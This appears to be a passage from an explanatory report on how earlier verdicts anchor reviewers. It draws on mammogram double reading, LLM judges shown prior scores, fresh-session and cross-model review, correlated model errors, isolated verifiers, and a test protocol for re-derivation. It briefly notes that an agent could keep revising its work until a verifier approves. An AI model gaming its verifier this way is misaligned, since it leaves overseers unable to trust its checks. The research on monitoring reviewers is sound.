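The same problem arises when a second examiner verifying a match knows what the first one decided. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that such verification reinforces errors and makes them look corroborated. They want laboratories to abandon it, but say researchers still need to find out how well blind verification works.

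Breast cancer screening provides much more data, because in many European countries two people read every mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centers. For 34% of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. If the two readers disagreed about whether to recall a woman for further tests, a third reader or a group decided.

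When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled 2.3% of women either way. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall. If the second reader agrees because of that influence, the case also skips the third reader, who might have caught a mistake.

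When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the second reader could see it. There were about 31 false alarms per 1,000 women with blind reading and 33 without it, and the number of cancers found was nearly the same. However, most centers used only one of the two methods, so other differences between centers may explain part of the result. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, and the second reader's later decision can't have influenced them. But six centers that used both methods showed a similar drop in recalls.

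A blind second reading can add false alarms even when it catches what the first reading missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. So 21% of the first readers' recalls found a cancer, compared with 13% of the additional recalls.

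### Model judges shown an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score other models' work. If the system sends weak work back for revision, the old score may still be in the context when the judge scores the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score influences the new one.

The experiment used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, covering summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a text needed at least 4 to be accepted. The texts stayed the same across three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and stated a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between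 0 and 3.99 but presented as genuine. The third mentioned the revision but gave no score. The experiment produced 185,271 valid ratings.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
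| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The judges had no information showing that the earlier score was random, so the lower marks alone do not prove that they deferred too much.

The effect of the earlier score's size is more telling, because 1.0 is a much worse verdict than 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.0 with no earlier score, and about 4.4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It must have given at least one of those earlier scores the wrong weight. On one of the summaries, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score.

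The researchers also used 441 messages from a company's compliance system. An older classifier had labeled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had checked the labels. The classifier was right about 219 and wrong about 222.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 wrong labels when it didn't see them. When the prompt included the wrong label, it corrected only 25, or 48% fewer. For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct label with a wrong one. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly on its own, but it switched to the wrong label in 17 of those cases (10%).

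Every label in this test was wrong, so the losses don't show that GPT-4.1 trusted the classifier too much. Working alone, GPT-4.1 was right about 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the classifier. When only one of them was right, it was the classifier 52 times and GPT-4.1 48 times. Someone who just wants the best label therefore has good reason to give the classifier's answer some weight. But a reviewer added to catch the classifier's mistakes is less useful if it sees the labels first.

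Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect. On the summary, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's mark by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.63 when the prompt required a separate analysis of each criterion. With a warning to disregard prior scores, the drop was 0.46, about the same as with the ordinary prompt. The warning worked better on the messages that the classifier had labeled correctly. There, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label, and it switched to that label in 4% of the cases it had got right, compared with 13% when it reasoned step by step.

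Reasoning did help GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors. It corrected 37% without seeing the label and 23% after seeing it, up from 22% and 11% with the ordinary prompt. Even with reasoning, it corrected far fewer errors when it saw the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant scores out of the prompt.

### Is a fresh session enough?

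A fresh session is a new model call without the conversation that produced the work. All the judges in that experiment worked in separate calls, but the earlier score still influenced them because it was in the prompt. A fresh session also doesn't remove conclusions contained in the work itself. If a discharge letter begins with "pneumonia", the reviewer still reads that diagnosis before anything else.

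Removing the conversation might still help, because the conversation contains the reasoning and choices that led to an error. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a finding that language models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from an outside source. A fresh session doesn't identify the work as the model's own.

Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote ten computer programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed the work in four ways, three times each. The F1 score in the table is high only if a review finds most of the planted errors and reports few other problems.

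| Type of review | Share of planted errors found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27% | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28% | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 22% | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21.7 |

The first version of the report, in March 2026, gave much stronger results for the fresh session. It tested only the first of the three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 and a single review in the same session scored 25.7. In the second run, the fresh session scored lower, at 25.0 against 28.6.

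In October, Song (2026) reanalyzed the data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* and excluded the third run of the same-session review. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been real output from the model. Across the remaining runs, the fresh session's advantage was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The advantage would have been significant if the excluded run, which had a low score of 19.4, had been included.

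One result held up in the reanalysis. A review in a fresh session scored clearly better than a second review in the same session, which reported more false problems. But the fresh-session reviews were often in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring program looked for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some errors reported in English.

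Starting a fresh session still takes little effort, and these results show no sign that it does harm. They suggest that a developer who already has one review from the original session should not request a second review in that session.

### Adding a second model

Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent:

- **Context:** the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
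- **Time:** the reviewer has no memory of earlier rounds of review.
- **Structure:** the reviewer does not rank below the author in the system.
- **Model:** the reviewer is a different model.

A fresh session of the same model can provide every kind except the last. Song tested that one by giving the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them scored significantly higher than Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at about 32, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24 and 27, depending on whether it saw the original request.

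Using a second model helped when Song combined two reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found.

The two models may miss different errors, or GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%. That difference was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from using a stronger one.

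Several other features of the study also make the gain uncertain:

- The scoring program could credit a review for pointing to the right line, even if it described a different problem there.
- Claude's reviews exist only as summaries that another session wrote down, so nobody can check them against the raw output.
- The mixed pair in the headline result was among the best. Depending on the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.
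- GPT-5.4 could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was.

The two models came from different developers, but their findings were also not fully independent. If they had been, the models would have found about 24 errors in common instead of 35, and about 96 between them. Some errors were probably easy for any model to find and others were hard for all of them.

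A reviewer from another developer can introduce its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT and Gemini to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because it hadn't learned about it.

### Correlated errors

Multiple-choice tests show how often different models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, where each question had one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

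Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two strongest models available may therefore be less independent than expected. Part of this pattern could come from mistakes in the answer key, because strong models that answer correctly where the key is wrong are counted as sharing an error.

A model judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

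When judges make correlated errors, adding more of them soon stops helping. Suppose there are k judges, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

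A majority vote can also do worse than the best model taking part. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes doesn't show which answer is right. The vote did worse partly because weaker models' answers counted as much as stronger models' answers. Using only the best model, however, requires knowing in advance which one it is.

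Asking one model the same question many times has a different limit, because repetition strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. If a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of 25 answers will be right 98% of the time, but if it is correct only 30% of the time, the majority will be right less than 2% of the time. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, none of which consistently improved accuracy.

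On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so these questions seem to lead models to the wrong answer, and voting among the models can't fix that. On 53% of the mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, those models also gave the same wrong answer, even though many wrong answers were possible.

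Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then removed the question. They showed models 32 random characters, then told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models correlated as highly as 0.35. Models can therefore agree because of shared habits, even when they have no relevant knowledge.

The tests had at most 100 questions each, so they could have missed a gain of several points. On one set of factual questions, for example, voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 74% to 80% but hardly changed the scores of most other models. The five models were also much weaker than the flagship models of late 2026.

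Agreement between models is more useful in some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and used a group of other models to choose among them. On all seven tests, the group's choice was right more often than the first model's most common answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes this to different models' errors being less correlated than one model's. The kind of question probably matters too, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, while wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another and split the vote, leaving the right answer with the most votes.

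### Verifiers that recompute the result

A reviewer can check the evidence instead of relying on agreement. In *VeriHarness* (2026), an agent called the challenger examines claims that several attempts at a task agree on. It recalculates figures from the raw data, checks labels such as the currency against the source, and looks for requirements that every attempt missed. These requirements are especially hard to find by comparing the attempts, because none of the attempts addresses them.

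In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that does not see how another agent reached its result. The first agent writes reusable instructions for a task and produces output files. The verifier, running in a separate session, receives the task, the input data and those files, but not the first agent's conversation, reasoning or code. It works out the expected values from the inputs or looks up reference values, then writes a program that compares them with the output. If something fails, the first agent gets the list of failures and tries again, up to three times.

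The researchers compared the verifier's decisions on 84 tasks with the results of hidden tests.

| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved | 33 | 25 |
| Verifier rejected | 8 | 18 |

The verifier agreed with the hidden tests in 51 cases (61%). Without its verdict, the work had a 49% chance of being good. Approval raised that chance to 57%, and rejection lowered it to 31%. Approval had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, compared with 8 for the doctor's diagnosis in the earlier example.

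The weak result shows that an independent reviewer can still judge poorly. Of the 25 cases the verifier wrongly approved, 12 failed only a few of the hidden tests and 11 were partly correct, such as a file in the right format with wrong numbers. In five of the eight cases it wrongly rejected, its own tests had failed to run. Approval may also be weaker evidence of correctness because the first agent could keep revising its work until the verifier approved.

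Yan and colleagues checked that the verifier was isolated. The hidden tests were never in the software environment where the agents worked, and the agents' logs contained no references to them. The one exception was that a single pass-or-fail signal from the hidden tests could be used when the verifier wrote a deeper set of tests.

The verifier can also open the output files before it calculates anything, so the result it is checking may still influence it. A stricter design would follow the fingerprint examiners' order, with the verifier recording its expected values before the software shows it the output.

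### A protocol for testing re-derivation

An agent that approves a correct verdict may have worked it out again from the evidence or simply copied it. Its final answer is the same in both cases, so a test has to change the verdict and the evidence separately. Four conditions are enough to show the difference:

1. The agent sees the evidence and no verdict.
2. It sees the same evidence with a correct verdict.
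3. It sees the same evidence with a wrong verdict.
4. It sees the verdict from condition 2, but the researchers have changed the evidence so that this verdict no longer fits.

This example uses 100 invented patients who are short of breath, each with either pneumonia or heart failure. In condition 4, the researchers might leave "pneumonia" in a patient's notes but replace the X-ray and blood results with ones that clearly indicate heart failure. Every run starts in a fresh session. The table gives invented results for two agents, one that mostly copies and one that mostly checks.

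| Correct diagnoses out of 100 | Agent that copies | Agent that checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence only | 80 | 80 |
| 2. Correct verdict | 98 | 90 |
| 3. Wrong verdict | 12 | 74 |
| 4. Changed evidence, old verdict | 10 | 72 |

Comparing conditions 1 and 2 gives the number of rescues. Assuming that no correct verdict made a right answer wrong, the copying agent had 18 rescues out of a possible 20 and the checking agent had 10. Comparing conditions 1 and 3 gives the number of overrides. Assuming that no wrong verdict corrected an error, the copying agent had 68 overrides out of a possible 80 and the checking agent had 6.

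The clearest sign of re-derivation comes from conditions 2 and 4. The verdict is worded the same in both, so an agent can be right both times only if its answer follows the evidence. The copying agent was right both times for at most 10 patients, since it was right about only 10 in condition 4. The checking agent was right both times for at least 62. The reversed-conclusion test by Gong and colleagues instead kept the receiver's evidence the same and changed the message.

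Condition 4 also guards against a misleading result in condition 3, where an agent might reject a planted verdict only because it is oddly worded. Condition 2 would reveal an agent that rejects every verdict it sees. The changed cases also need a run without a verdict, in case they are harder than the originals. Suppose both agents again got 80 right on that run.

An ordinary accuracy test could favor the wrong agent. If 95% of the earlier verdicts in the test are correct, the copying agent will be right 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 12 = 93.7% of the time, and the checking agent 89.2%. If only 70% are correct, the copying agent will be right 72.2% of the time and the checking agent 85.2%. The copying agent scores higher whenever more than about 89% of the verdicts are correct.

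The copying agent, however, is nearly useless as a reviewer. It agrees with 98% of correct verdicts and 88% of wrong ones, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.88, or 1.1. If a diagnosis is 67% likely to be right, this agent's agreement raises that probability only to 69%. The checking agent agrees with 90% of correct verdicts and 26% of wrong ones, so its agreement raises the probability to 87%. Hiding the verdict would improve the checking agent slightly as a reviewer and the copying agent much more. Each would then match 80% of correct verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, and a match would raise the probability to 89%.

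These calculations assume that wrong verdicts are spread evenly over easy and hard cases. Real mistakes tend to occur on hard cases, where the reviewer is also more likely to be wrong. Researchers should therefore take the wrong verdicts in condition 3 from mistakes that doctors or upstream agents actually made. They should also run each case several times, so that they don't mistake chance variation for an override. Because of contextual drag, they should run the test both with and without an instruction to check the verdict.
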